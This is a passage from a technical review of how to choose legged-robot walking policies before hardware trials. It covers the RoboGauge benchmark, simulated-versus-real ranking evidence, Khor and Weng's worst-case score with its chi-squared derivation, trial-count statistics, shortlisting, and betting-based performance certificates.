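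A fixed script of commands is also useful. With random commands, one policy's error in forward speed over 50 seconds averaged 0.142 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.019 m/s between runs. Zhao and colleagues used a script to compare two other policies, whose errors of 0.116 and 0.097 m/s also differed by 0.019 m/s. A single 50-second random test could easily put such a pair in the wrong order. Extending the random test to 500 seconds cut the standard deviation to 0.003 m/s. A script avoids the long test by giving every policy the same commands, but it measures performance only on those commands.

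Reducing the noise in a test does not make it a better predictor of the real robot. Zhao and colleagues had no motion-capture system, so they judged transfer to hardware by whether the robot stayed stable and finished the task. One of their comparisons suggests that a second simulator can show differences that matter on hardware. They trained two policies to perform the same dance on a G1, one of them with a penalty for changing its output sharply when its sensor readings changed slightly. Both danced on the real robot, but without the penalty the motors vibrated audibly. In MuJoCo, the second simulator, the policy without the penalty also had higher joint acceleration and jerk, a difference that a count of completed dances would have missed.

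### How RoboGauge scores a policy

RoboGauge, which Wu and colleagues designed for the Go2, is a much more thorough sim-to-sim test. The policies train in Isaac Gym, an older relative of Isaac Lab, and RoboGauge tests them in MuJoCo on seven terrains: flat ground, waves, obstacles, slopes up and down, and stairs up and down. Every terrain except flat ground has ten levels of difficulty. The height of each stair, for example, ranges from 8 cm at the easiest level to 23 cm at the hardest. RoboGauge repeats the tests at nine friction settings from 0.2 to 1.0.

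On each terrain the robot receives commands for top speed, sudden stops and abrupt diagonal changes of direction, and must also walk to a target. RoboGauge measures eight things and converts each to a number m between 0 and 1, with 1 the best. They are the accuracy of linear and turning speed, motor power, distance from joint limits, sideways tilt, smoothness of torque, balance, and the margin before the feet slip. A weighted geometric mean combines them into a quality score:

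Q = (m₁^w₁ × m₂^w₂ × … × m₈^w₈)^(1/Σw)

The weight w is 2 for measures of task completion and 1 for the rest. One bad result lowers a geometric mean more than it lowers an ordinary average. Suppose two of the eight measures have weight 2, and a policy gets 0.9 on everything except one measure of weight 1, where it gets 0.1. Its quality is 0.72, compared with 0.82 for the ordinary weighted average. A zero on any measure makes the whole score zero.

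RoboGauge then averages only the lowest 50% of scores for each type of command, so that high scores on easy commands don't offset low scores on hard ones. The resulting score is pessimistic, but only about the conditions included in the simulator.

To find the highest level a policy can pass, the program uses a binary search. It tries a level with five random seeds and moves up if the robot reaches the target at least 80% of the time, or down if it does not. If L is the highest level passed, the score for that terrain and friction is

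S = 0.09 × (L − 1) + 0.19 × Q

A policy that passes level 8 with a quality of 0.5 scores 0.725, and one that passes level 7 with perfect quality scores 0.73. The final score is the average over the nine friction settings and then the seven terrains. Because difficulty contributes up to 0.81 of the maximum score of 1, the score mainly measures how difficult a terrain the robot can cross. A laboratory that wants a smooth walk on a flat floor would need different weights.

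### How RoboGauge compares with the real Go2

Wu and colleagues checked RoboGauge's measurements against a real Go2. They measured the robot's speed with twelve motion-capture cameras and used its onboard sensors for the rest. They compared six of RoboGauge's eight measures on flat ground and 10 cm stairs. On the 0-to-1 scale, RoboGauge's average error for tracking commands was 0.056, against 0.088 for the training simulator. For the safety measures, which are motor power and joint limits, it was 0.012 against 0.033.

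The tracking average obscures a difference between turning speed and linear speed. RoboGauge was much closer on turning speed, with an error of 0.024 against the training simulator's 0.155. On the stairs, the real robot scored 0.27 for turning accuracy; RoboGauge predicted 0.25 and the training simulator predicted 0.57. The training simulator was closer on linear speed, with an error of 0.022 against RoboGauge's 0.087.

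RoboGauge's error in linear speed may not change how it ranks policies. Its prediction was 0.08 to 0.10 too low in all four test conditions, so it might be equally low for every policy. But Wu and colleagues made this comparison with only one model, so we can't tell whether the error is the same for others. They also picked a model that had done well in training and badly on the robot, which is the kind most likely to make the training simulator look poor.

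The evidence on ranking comes from tests of several policies on the real Go2. The paper's own policy blends the outputs of several small networks, and CTS, HIM and DreamWaQ are earlier training methods. The stair test used smooth tiles with steps 15.5 cm high.

| Policy | RoboGauge score | Sideways pulls survived | Tile stairs | 30 cm obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' own | 0.671 | 18/20 | 85/85 | 17/20 |
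| CTS | 0.579 | 11/20 | 18/85 | 0/20 |
| HIM | 0.538 | 8/20 | 24/85 | 0/20 |
| DreamWaQ | 0.505 | 7/20 | 12/85 | 0/20 |
| Unitree's built-in controller | not scored | 5/20 | 85/85 | 0/20 |

The RoboGauge scores rank the four policies in the same order as the sideways-pull test, which a random ordering would do one time in 24. The top-scoring policy also did best on every test. Its lead in RoboGauge was clearest on obstacles, and it was the only policy to climb the real 30 cm obstacle. This is good evidence that RoboGauge can identify a policy that is much better than the rest.

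The order of the other three is less certain. CTS and HIM differ by three pulls out of 20, and two equally robust policies would differ by at least that much about four times in ten. On the stairs, HIM did slightly better than CTS, contrary to their scores. The stair counts may not be separate trials. Wu and colleagues mention that their policy completed "the 85 steps" faster than the built-in controller, so 18/85 probably means the robot climbed 18 steps.

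The error for CTS is more serious. In one of the two stair directions, CTS scored 0.746 in simulation, close to the winner's 0.775 and well above HIM's 0.514, but on the real stairs it did far worse than the winner. The tiles had a friction coefficient of 0.38, near the bottom of the range over which RoboGauge averages, so the average may have hidden a weakness on slippery steps. A laboratory that knows its floor's friction could look at the score for that friction alone.

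The built-in controller climbed the stairs as reliably as the best policy but survived the fewest pulls, so no single score can rank controllers correctly for both tasks.

The scores also came from slightly different tests. Wu and colleagues limited commands to 1 m/s for HIM and DreamWaQ, which do not support separate speed ranges for each terrain, but allowed up to 2 m/s for CTS and their own policy. CTS scored lowest of the four on flat ground, perhaps partly because of the faster commands.

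Most importantly for choosing a checkpoint, the four policies came from different training methods. Wu and colleagues trained each method with three seeds and kept the policy with the highest RoboGauge score. They report hardware results for only one policy per method. Running the rejected policies on the robot too would have shown whether the score can rank policies that are nearly alike. They also observe that RoboGauge scores stayed steady during training while the terrain levels reached in Isaac Gym fluctuated. The steady scores could mean either that the checkpoints were equally good or that the test did not detect their differences.

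### Simulated and real performance on humanoids

For humanoids, the best evidence that simulation can be accurate comes from *HuMBLE*, a project by the RAI Institute and Boston Dynamics. The researchers gave the same speed commands to simulated and real versions of three robots, the Atlas R1, the Atlas D1 and the G1. The Atlas R1 results cover 20 commands, including walking backwards at 1.5 m/s and turning on the spot at 3 rad/s. Once the robot had settled into each motion, the real robot's linear speed error was within 0.05 m/s of the simulated error for 16 commands, and its turning speed error was within 0.10 rad/s of the simulated error for 19.

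These gaps are small compared with the commanded speeds, but they can exceed the differences between good policies. The gap in linear speed error averages 0.037 m/s over the 20 commands, about twice the 0.019 m/s difference between the two AGILE policies. Part of the gap is common to most commands, since the real robot usually did slightly worse than the simulated one. Other policies might share that part, but *HuMBLE* cannot show whether they do because it compares simulation with reality only for its own policy on each robot.

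In *LocoManiLab*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared how three policies ranked in simulation and on a real humanoid, a G1. The policies direct the robot to open a fridge, carry a cup and handle boxes on a conveyor, while a separate controller keeps it balanced. Average success was 76.7%, 53.3% and 50.0% in simulation and 70.0%, 53.3% and 46.7% on the robot, so the overall order was the same. But the second and third policies swapped places on the cup task.

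Three policies fall into the right order by chance one time in six. On the robot, second place beat third by only 16 successes to 14 in 30 trials. The simulated and real tests also used different networks, because Wang and colleagues trained each policy on simulated demonstrations for the simulated tests and on real ones for the robot. Their result suggests that a training method that does better in simulation also does better on hardware, which helps in choosing a method but is little help in choosing which saved checkpoint to load.

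### Rankings of robot-arm policies

Research on robot arms has tested simulated rankings more directly. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the physics simulator with a neural network that predicts what the robot's camera will see after each action. Its ranking of eight policies had a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with a leaderboard of real-world results. *DREAM* (2026) reconstructs a real scene in simulation, and it ranked three policies correctly on two tasks. Simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points too low in all but one case, but the order was still correct because the error was similar for each policy. Walking adds repeated impacts and the risk of falling, so a simulator that is accurate for arms may not be as accurate for walking.

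*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that Pearson's coefficient, the usual measure of a straight-line relationship between simulated and real performance, can be unstable when policies have similar real success rates. For choosing a policy, it favours rank correlation and mean maximum rank violation. The latter finds, for each policy, the largest real performance gap between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps over all policies. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 90%, 88% and 40%. Spearman's rank correlation is 0.5 whether the simulator swaps the top two or the bottom two, but the mean maximum rank violation is 1.3 percentage points for the first swap and 32 for the second.

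*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) is the closest match to the checkpoint problem because it follows individual training runs. For one policy learning to pack a toy, simulated and real success both peaked at iteration 5,000 and had dropped considerably by iteration 7,000. Choosing by simulated success would have correctly ruled out the last checkpoint. But each checkpoint had only 16 to 27 episodes. With 20 episodes, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so this many episodes can confirm a large decline but can't rank checkpoints that differ by a few points.

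## The case for ranking policies by their worst case near the simulation

Improving the simulator is meant to bring the simulated state distribution q closer to the robot's distribution p. Khor and Weng leave q as it is and rank policies by the lowest average reward each could get if the robot visited the same states in different proportions.

They treat choosing a checkpoint as a ranking problem. If policy 2 actually performs better than policy 1, so that E_p₁[ψ] < E_p₂[ψ], the task is to find scores I₁ < I₂ before anyone runs the robot.

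If engineers knew p, they could use importance sampling instead of a pessimistic score. They would multiply the reward of each simulated state by p(s)/q(s), so a state five times as common on the robot as in the simulator would count five times, and the average would equal the real performance. Since nobody knows p in advance, Khor and Weng replace it with ρ, the distribution within a set distance of q that gives the lowest average reward.

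They also state a theorem that this score ranks policies at least as well as the simulated average does, and report G1 tests in support of it. But we can work out which policies the score favours from the formula alone.

### From simulated walking to a score

The procedure starts by simulating each policy until the estimate of its average performance is precise enough. Khor and Weng measure precision by the relative half-width, which is half the width of the confidence interval divided by the estimated average. One limit they used was 3% at 95% confidence.

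The invented policy from earlier is upright 90% of the time (reward 1), leaning 9% (reward 0.5) and fallen 1% (reward 0). Its average reward is 0.945 with a standard deviation of 0.172, so about 141 independent states narrow the confidence interval's half-width to 3% of the average. Estimating the 1% probability that the policy is fallen with the same relative precision takes about 420,000 states, because falls are rare. A real run needs more time steps than this, because successive steps resemble each other.

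The worst case depends heavily on rare bad states, so a sample that gives a precise average may still give an imprecise worst case. A sample of 141 independent states has a 24% chance of containing no falls, and the policy would then score too well. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) prove in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* that a worst case computed from a sample is, on average, too optimistic, by an amount that shrinks as the sample grows. Simulating every candidate for the same long time is therefore safer.

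Next, a program turns the recording into a distribution over a finite list of states. Khor and Weng describe each moment by its reward terms, such as the one for an upright torso, instead of by all the sensor readings. They round the values to a fixed number of decimals and count how often each combination occurs. The share of time spent in a combination is its q(s).

Working with reward terms keeps the list of states short. The G1's 29 joints have 29 angles and 29 speeds, so even ten levels for each would give 10⁵⁸ states. The reward has six terms, which give only 10⁶ combinations at ten levels each. Khor and Weng say most solvers can handle up to between 10⁶ and 10⁹ states, depending on the hardware.

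The program then finds the worst distribution ρ by solving this problem:

minimize Σ ψ(s) ρ(s)

subject to

Σ ρ(s) = 1

0 ≤ ρ(s) ≤ 1 for every state s

Σ [ρ(s)²/q(s) − ρ(s)] ≤ k

The first two constraints make ρ a probability distribution, and the third keeps it within radius k of q. If ψ measures risk instead of reward, the program maximizes the sum, because a high value is then bad. The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global one.

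For the three-state policy with k = 0.25, the solution cuts the upright share from 90% to 75.6%. It raises the leaning share from 9% to 20.7% and the fallen share from 1% to 3.75%. The average reward drops from 0.945 to 0.859, which is the policy's worst-case score. Repeating the calculation for each policy with the same k and sorting the scores gives the ranking.

The distribution ρ is not a forecast of what the robot will do. In the invented example, the real robot spent less time leaning and more time fallen than under ρ. Khor and Weng note that ρ is not necessarily closer to p than q is.

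Replacing sensor readings with reward terms does not change the score, apart from rounding. If two states have the same reward, shifting weight from one to the other can't lower the average, so the worst distribution scales both weights by the same factor. This also holds for states with different reward terms but the same total. The score therefore depends only on how often each total reward occurs, and the program could use the total in place of the six terms.

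It doesn't need a general solver either, because *Computing lower expectations with respect to total variation distance and chi-squared divergence* (De Bock, 2026) gives an exact formula for the answer at every radius once the states are sorted by reward. Levy and colleagues note that solving such a problem for n samples takes time proportional to n log n, about the time needed to sort them. An engineer could treat every recorded time step as its own state and skip the rounding.

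### The constraint is a chi-squared limit

Khor and Weng describe k as a limit on the KL divergence, which is

KL = Σ ρ(s) ln(ρ(s)/q(s))

The KL divergence is zero when ρ equals q and grows as they move apart. The researchers replace it with an upper bound to get a quadratic constraint, which standard solvers handle well. Since ln x is never greater than x − 1, each term ρ ln(ρ/q) is at most ρ²/q − ρ. Keeping the sum of these upper bounds below k therefore keeps the KL divergence below k.

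The larger sum is exactly the chi-squared divergence, another common measure of the distance between distributions:

Σ (ρ − q)²/q = Σ ρ²/q − 2Σρ + Σq = Σ ρ²/q − 1

Because Σρ = 1, the right-hand side equals the sum in the constraint. So the program finds the worst average among all distributions within a chi-squared divergence of k from q.

This guarantees a tighter KL limit than the one they state. The KL divergence is the average of ln(ρ/q) when states occur with frequencies ρ. An average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average, and the average of ρ/q under ρ is Σρ²/q, which is at most 1 + k. Hence

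KL ≤ ln(1 + k)

At k = 2.5 the limit is 1.25, and at k = 6 it is 1.95.

The program is therefore less pessimistic than it would be under a true KL limit of k. For example, if a bad state takes up 5% of simulated time and k = 0.5, its share can rise to 20% under the chi-squared constraint, compared with 38% under a KL limit. A radius of 2.5 in this method is not equivalent to a KL radius of 2.5 in other work.

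Under both limits, a state that never occurred in the simulator must have zero weight, because dividing by q(s) = 0 makes the divergence infinite. The worst case is therefore always a reweighting of states that did occur there.

The central step in distributionally robust optimization is finding the worst average over a set of distributions. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) survey the field in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* and trace it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. They credit Ben-Tal and colleagues and Wang and colleagues with later defining the set as everything within some distance of a reference distribution. Researchers in this field usually search for the decision with the best worst case. Khor and Weng apply only the worst-case calculation to existing policies, without retraining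 them.

### The mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation

When k is small enough, the worst-case score has a simple formula, which Duchi and Namkoong (2016) derive in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* for losses, where a high value is bad. The same steps work for reward. Let μ be the mean reward in simulation and σ its standard deviation, both taken over simulated states. Write the new distribution as

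ρ(s) = q(s) × (1 + u(s))

so that u(s) is the relative change in how often state s occurs. Because ρ and q both add up to 1, the average of u under q is zero. The chi-squared divergence is the average of u², so the constraint says that this average is at most k. The new mean reward is

μ + average of u(s) × (ψ(s) − μ)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second term cannot be lower than −√k × σ. It reaches that value when

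u(s) = −√k × (ψ(s) − μ)/σ

This choice makes each state rarer or more common in proportion to how far its reward is above or below the mean. So the score is

worst-case score = μ − √k × σ

For the three-state policy at k = 0.25, this gives 0.945 − 0.5 × 0.172 = 0.859, the same answer as the program.

The formula holds only while no weight ρ(s) is negative. The state with the highest reward, ψ_max, loses the most weight, and its weight stays at or above zero as long as

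k ≤ σ²/(ψ_max − μ)²

The limit depends on the shape of the reward distribution. It is 9.7 for the three-state policy, which gets the top reward most of the time and occasionally a much lower one. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the limit is 1/3.

Above the limit, the program gives the best states no weight and reweights the rest. De Bock's formula covers this case. If m is the share of simulated time spent in the states that remain, and μ_m and σ_m are the mean and standard deviation within them, the score is

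μ_m − σ_m × √(mk − (1 − m))

With m = 1, this is the simple formula. Kuhn and colleagues show that the simple formula never exceeds the exact score, but it can be much too low. For rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the exact score at k = 2.5 is 0.127, and the simple formula gives 0.044. At k = 6, the exact score is 0.063, and the simple formula gives −0.21, which is below the lowest possible reward.

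### The average over the worst states

At any radius, the score can also be read as a lower bound on the average reward in the worst 1/(1 + k) of simulated time. This fraction is 29% at k = 2.5 and 14% at k = 6.

To see why, consider a distribution that keeps only the worst 1/(1 + k) of the time and multiplies its weight by 1 + k, so that the total is 1 again. The ratio ρ/q is then at most 1 + k everywhere, so Σρ²/q is at most 1 + k and the chi-squared divergence is at most k. This distribution therefore satisfies the program's constraint, so the program's minimum average is no higher than the average under this distribution.

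In finance and statistics, the average over a worst tail is called conditional value-at-risk. Levy and colleagues study it alongside the chi-squared worst case and define it as a worst case too, with a cap on how much any sample's weight may grow. *High Probability and Risk-Averse Guarantees for a Stochastic Accelerated Primal-Dual Method* (2023) gives a reason to prefer it to a percentile, which marks only where the tail begins, not how bad the outcomes beyond that point are. This matters for a robot if one policy stumbles in its worst moments while another falls.

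The tail average can be close to the score or well above it. When rewards are evenly spread and k = 2.5, the tail average is 0.143 and the score is 0.127. The gap can be much larger when the worst states are much rarer than 1/(1 + k), because the tail then also includes many good states, while the program can concentrate its weight on the few bad ones.

### Two policies whose order depends on the radius

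Two invented policies show how the score trades average reward against steadiness. Policy A earns 0.95 half the time and 0.85 the other half, so its mean is 0.90 and its standard deviation is 0.05. Policy B earns 1.0 in 95% of cases and 0.2 in the rest, so its mean is 0.96 and its standard deviation is 0.174.

| Radius k | Worst share of time, 1/(1 + k) | Highest share of a state with q = 1% | Score of A | Score of B |
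|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1% | 0.900 | 0.960 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 4% | 0.884 | 0.905 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 8% | 0.865 | 0.837 |
| 2.5 | 29% | 17% | 0.850 | 0.684 |
| 6 | 14% | 25% | 0.850 | 0.533 |

Simulated average reward favours B. So does the worst-case score at k = 0.1, but by k = 0.5 A is ahead. Setting the two formulas equal gives the radius at which they tie:

√k = (0.96 − 0.90)/(0.174 − 0.05) ≈ 0.48, so k ≈ 0.23

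At that radius, B spends 15.5% of the time in its bad state instead of 5%, and A receives its lower reward 74% of the time instead of half. Both policies then average 0.876.

A's score stays at 0.85 from k = 1 upwards, because the program has already put all the weight on the lower of A's two rewards. B's score keeps falling until it reaches 0.2 at k = 19. At k = 2.5, B's score is 0.684, far below the average of 0.86 over its worst 29% of moments, because most of those moments have full reward.

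### What the radius decides

While the simple formula holds, reducing the standard deviation by one unit raises the score as much as adding √k to the average reward. At k = 0, the score ranks policies by their simulated average. At a very large radius, each policy's score is the reward in its single worst state, so if every candidate fell at least once in simulation and all falls earn the same reward, they all get the same score.

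Checkpoints on a training plateau have such similar averages that even a small radius can change their order. Suppose two checkpoints average 0.900 and 0.905, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.10. The steadier one moves ahead at k = 0.01. With a radius near 2.5, the score ranks such candidates mostly by how bad their low-reward states are and how often they occur, and the average has little influence.

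Raising k further can also reverse an earlier change in the ranking, so a larger radius does not always move the ranking in one direction. Suppose policy C earns 1.0 or 0.8 with equal chance, and policy D earns 0.9 with probability 0.99 and 0.6 otherwise. Their means are 0.900 and 0.897, so C leads at k = 0. At k = 1, D leads by 0.867 to 0.800 because it rarely does badly. Above k = 10.6, C leads again because its worst reward is higher.

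Khor and Weng give no rule for choosing k. They say it need not be small and that the best value is hard to determine. They advise basing the choice on the deviation the user can accept or on what the user already knows about the simulator's accuracy. They chose the two values they highlight, 2.5 and 6, after seeing that these did well against rankings measured on the robot.

Knowledge about one kind of event can at least suggest a scale. If a state takes up a share a of simulated time, the radius needed to let it rise to a share b is

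k = (b − a)²/(a(1 − a))

An engineer who sees falls in 1% of simulated time and expects at most 5% on the robot would get a radius of k = 0.16. B still ranks above A at that radius, but far below it at 2.5. The estimate accounts only for falls, and other differences between the simulator and the robot could require a larger radius.

Using the same k for every policy also assumes that the simulator's error is about the same for each. A gait that exploits faulty physics may be steady in simulation but differ from its real behaviour much more than other gaits do. Robot trials could show which policies need a larger radius, but they would also measure real performance directly. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, a later paper by Weng, Chen and Mahboob, takes that approach, combining a few real trials with a set of simulators.

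### Reasons to prefer a steady policy

The main argument for the score is that a steady policy has less to lose when the states change in frequency. Kuhn and colleagues give an inequality that makes this precise:

|E_p[ψ] − E_q[ψ]| ≤ σ × √(chi-squared divergence of p from q)

For the same divergence, the bound on the change in average reward is 3.5 times as large for B as for A. Reweighting can lower B's average reward to 0.2 but cannot lower A's below 0.85. This is a reason to choose A when all we know about the gap between the simulation and the robot is that it exists.

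But that reason applies only if the engineer wants protection against the worst case rather than the policy most likely to be better. If A averages 0.90 on the robot, as it does in simulation, B beats it as long as B's bad state takes up less than 12.5% of the time. If A always earns its lower reward, that threshold rises to 18.75%. An engineer who expects B's bad state to become twice as common should therefore choose B, even though worst-case ranking with any radius above 0.23 puts A first.

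Economists have studied the same preference in people. Kuhn and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, in which many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mixture, even though the unknown urn may offer equal or better odds. In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler turned this attitude into a rule for choosing the option whose lowest expected value over all plausible distributions is highest. The worst-case score follows this rule, which is a consistent way to be cautious but doesn't imply that the cautious ranking will match how the policies rank on the robot.

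A fall can break the robot, which may matter far more than the reward lost in simulation, so an engineer could reasonably accept a lower average reward to avoid rare disasters. As et al. (2025), in *SPiDR*, apply similar caution during training by including uncertainty about the sim-to-real gap in the safety constraints. They report that their policies stayed safe and performed well on two real robotic platforms. This supports planning for an unknown gap, but their method changes how policies learn and does not rank finished ones.

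Another argument comes from statistical theory, but it concerns a different kind of error. Duchi and Namkoong penalize variance to guard against having too few samples. Policies or models with high variance are more exposed to the winner's curse. In their classification experiments, the penalty improved accuracy on rare classes and slightly reduced it on common ones.

Their guarantees don't carry over to a radius of 2.5. Their method uses a radius of 2c/n, where n is the number of samples and c sets the confidence level, so the radius shrinks as data accumulate. With 10,000 samples and c = 3, it is 0.0006. But the radius for the sim-to-real gap has to stay large however long the simulator runs.

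The score can also penalize harmless variation. In Khor and Weng's method, ψ is the reward at a single moment, which varies within every stride of a healthy walk. Policy A could be a gait that earns 0.95 in one half of each stride and 0.85 in the other. At k = 0.23, the robot spends 74% of its time in the lower-reward half in the worst case, even though the two halves always alternate. This can happen because the program reweights states without accounting for their order. Averaging the reward over whole strides before computing the score would remove this variation while still counting strides that go badly.

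## The case for letting statistically planned robot tests decide

Every simulated score depends on an assumption about the robot. Ranking policies in a better simulator assumes that the remaining errors don't change their order, and ranking them by worst case assumes that the same radius is appropriate for every policy. Only tests on the robot can show whether these assumptions hold, so some researchers count only robot trials as evidence. They use simulation only to save trials, by choosing which policies to test or by making each trial more informative. A bad simulator wastes robot time and may cause a good policy to be missed, but it can't make a bad policy pass.

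The obvious objection is that robot trials are expensive, and the arithmetic shows how expensive.

### How many trials a decision takes

A policy that fails in a share f of trials passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − f)^n. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest failure rate that n clean trials leave possible at 95% confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a policy completes 10 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 26%. After 30 trials without a failure, the limit is 9.5%. Getting it below 5% takes 59 such trials, and getting it below 1% takes 299. At two minutes per trial, 299 trials take about ten hours, and a single failure means more trials are needed.

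Some published tests require less certainty. *Standard Test Methods For Response Robots* (2021), from the standards organization ASTM International, requires a robot to complete at least 10 repetitions with no faults, 20 with one fault or 30 with three to show 80% reliability with 80% confidence. A robot that fails 20% of the time would pass a test of exactly 10 repetitions 11% of the time. But if the tester may extend a faulty run to 20 repetitions and then to 30, the same robot has more chances to pass and does so 19.5% of the time, just under the 20% that the stated confidence allows.

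Comparing two policies takes far more trials than checking one. Suppose one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 95%, and an engineer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of trials for each policy is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.05) / 0.05² ≈ 430

At two minutes each, the 860 trials for the pair take almost 29 hours.

Measuring how well the robot walks, instead of recording only success or failure, can cut this number sharply. If the average speed errors of two policies differ by as much as the error typically varies between trials (one standard deviation), 16 trials per policy give the same 80% chance. A difference half as large requires 63 trials per policy. But speed errors during ordinary walking give little information about rare falls, so an engineer who mainly wants to avoid falls can't rely on these smaller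 trial counts.

### Testing only a shortlist

Running this many trials on each of several hundred checkpoints is not feasible. A laboratory can instead pick the few that perform best in simulation, test only those on the robot, and keep the one that performs best there.

Nai, You and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Hard-to-Simulate Objectives for Quadruped Locomotion*, tested a shortlist of policies on a four-legged Unitree Go1 to reduce the battery power it uses to walk. Simulators model this power poorly, so the team trained a small network on robot data to predict the battery current from the joints' torques and speeds. They then fine-tuned the walking policy in simulation under many settings, with a reward for low predicted current, and ran the six policies with the lowest predicted consumption on the robot. The policy that used the least power at 0.8 m/s became a starting point for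 the next round, and the team used the new recordings to improve the network.

After four rounds of testing, covering 24 policies on the robot, the final policy used 24 to 28% less power than the original, not counting what the robot draws with its motors idle. Nai and colleagues chose policies only by their results at 0.8 m/s. Choosing by measured power tends to overstate the saving, but the final policy saved about as much at 0.5 and 1.1 m/s, which were not used in the choice.

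For comparison, they trained policies with a standard formula for motor power and tested the 24 that the formula rated highest. The best of these saved only 5 to 12%. Among the tested policies, the formula's predicted savings correlated negatively with the real savings, and many policies predicted to save power used more. The learned predictor's estimates correlated positively with the real savings. The two sets of policies also had different training rewards, so the shortlist alone does not explain the gap in savings.

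The plateau example from earlier shows how much a shortlist can add. It has 100 checkpoints whose real performance varies with a standard deviation of 0.3, and simulated scores that correlate with real performance at 0.29. If the robot tests measure performance exactly, the chosen checkpoint beats the average one by the following amounts:

| How the engineer chooses | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Best of 100 in simulation, no robot tests | 0.22 |
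| Best on the robot out of 6 picked at random | 0.38 |
| Best on the robot out of the top 6 in simulation | 0.53 |
| Best on the robot out of all 100 | 0.75 |

Testing six randomly chosen checkpoints on the robot works better than relying on the simulator alone, and testing the six that score highest in simulation works better still. With a correlation of −0.29, however, the top six in simulation would yield a gain of only 0.20, about half the gain from random picks. An engineer who doubts the simulator could fill part of the shortlist at random. Real trials are noisy, so all the gains from robot testing would be somewhat smaller in practice.

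RACE, a score that Kim and colleagues calculate from recordings of successful robot-arm runs, could supply a shortlist of checkpoints without any simulation. It ignores deviations no larger than the usual differences between successful runs at similar moments. In their simulated tests with recorded demonstrations, the checkpoint with the highest RACE score was the best of 12 in 44% of training runs. The best checkpoint ranked in the top three in 75% of runs and in the top five in 95%, so a shortlist of five would nearly always have included it.

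Kim and colleagues also checked RACE against 1,800 trials on a real arm. They trained two kinds of policy on three tasks each, and ran ten checkpoints per task 30 times each. RACE's ranking agreed with real success better than rankings by prediction error did. They adjusted RACE's settings for each task, which probably helped, because using the same settings for every task lowered its average rank correlation in simulation from 0.80 to 0.69. They say the chosen checkpoints still need testing on the robot.

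RACE may suit walking less well because two checkpoints can both walk reliably with different gaits, and the one that moved less like the recordings would score lower.

Roboticists used a few real trials to guide a large simulated search well before the current methods. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013), in *The Transferability Approach*, observed that controllers with the best simulated scores often exploit badly modelled physics. They therefore searched for controllers that combined high simulated performance with a small predicted difference between simulated and real behaviour. They ran a few controllers on the robot and fitted a model that predicted this difference for the rest. About ten robot experiments were enough to find a good walking controller for a small four-legged robot.

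In *Robots That Can Adapt like Animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2015) stored about 13,000 simulated gaits for a six-legged robot. After damage to a leg, the robot tried the gait with the highest predicted speed and measured its actual speed. A statistical model then revised the predictions for similar gaits, and the robot tried the gait that now had the highest predicted speed. It repeated this until a tested gait reached at least 90% of the best speed predicted for any other, usually within two minutes.

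An engineer could use the same idea to learn about similar checkpoints from a trial of one. This would work only if similar checkpoints performed alike on the robot, but Zhou and colleagues found that neighbouring checkpoints performed very differently on a one-leg balance task.

### Betting against a candidate failure rate

Fixing the number of robot trials in advance can waste time, because the answer may be clear after ten. But stopping early invalidates an ordinary 95% confidence interval, whose 5% chance of being wrong assumes it is calculated once, after a planned number of trials. Someone who recalculates it after every trial and stops when they like the result has many chances to be wrong.

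*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses a method that lets testers check the results after every trial. The method produces a "certificate", an interval that contains the policy's true average performance with a stated probability. It works like betting against each possible value of the true average.

Let y be the outcome of a trial on a scale from 0 to 1, here 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Take a candidate value μ for the true failure rate, such as 30%. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and chooses a stake λ before each trial. The outcome then multiplies the wealth by

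1 + λ × (y − μ)

A negative stake is a bet that failures are rarer than μ. The stake must lie between −1/(1 − μ) and 1/μ so that the wealth cannot become negative.

If the candidate μ is the true failure rate, y − μ averages zero, so the game is fair whatever the stake and a gambler can get rich only by luck. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and 1/α is 20, so the program rejects a candidate when the wealth reaches 20. It plays the game against closely spaced candidates from 0 to 1, and the certificate runs from the lowest to the highest value it has not rejected.

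With a stake of −1 against a failure rate of 30%, each clean trial multiplies the wealth by 1.3. The wealth passes the rejection threshold of 20 on the twelfth clean trial, since 1.3¹² is about 23. A stake of −1.4 multiplies the wealth by 1.42 per clean trial and rejects the 30% rate after nine. But one failure leaves 30% of the wealth with the smaller stake and only 2% with the larger one. After a single failure, rejecting the 30% rate takes 17 clean trials in total with the smaller stake and 20 with the larger one.

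With the largest allowed stake, −1/0.7, the test becomes the earlier clean-run calculation. Each clean trial divides the gambler's wealth by 0.7, so the test rejects when 0.7^n falls below 5%, and one failure leaves the gambler with nothing. Smaller stakes need more clean trials to reject, but a failure doesn't wipe out the gambler's wealth. With a stake of −1 against every candidate failure rate, 30 clean trials rule out rates above 10.5%, compared with 9.5% for the fixed plan. After ten clean trials the difference is larger, 35% compared with 26%.

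### Using simulators to set the stakes

The best stake depends on the true average and variance of the outcomes, which nobody knows. Chen and Weng use a rule that goes back to John Kelly's 1956 work on gambling and information. It replaces the true values with a predicted mean m and variance v:

λ = κ × (m − μ) / (v + (m − μ)²)

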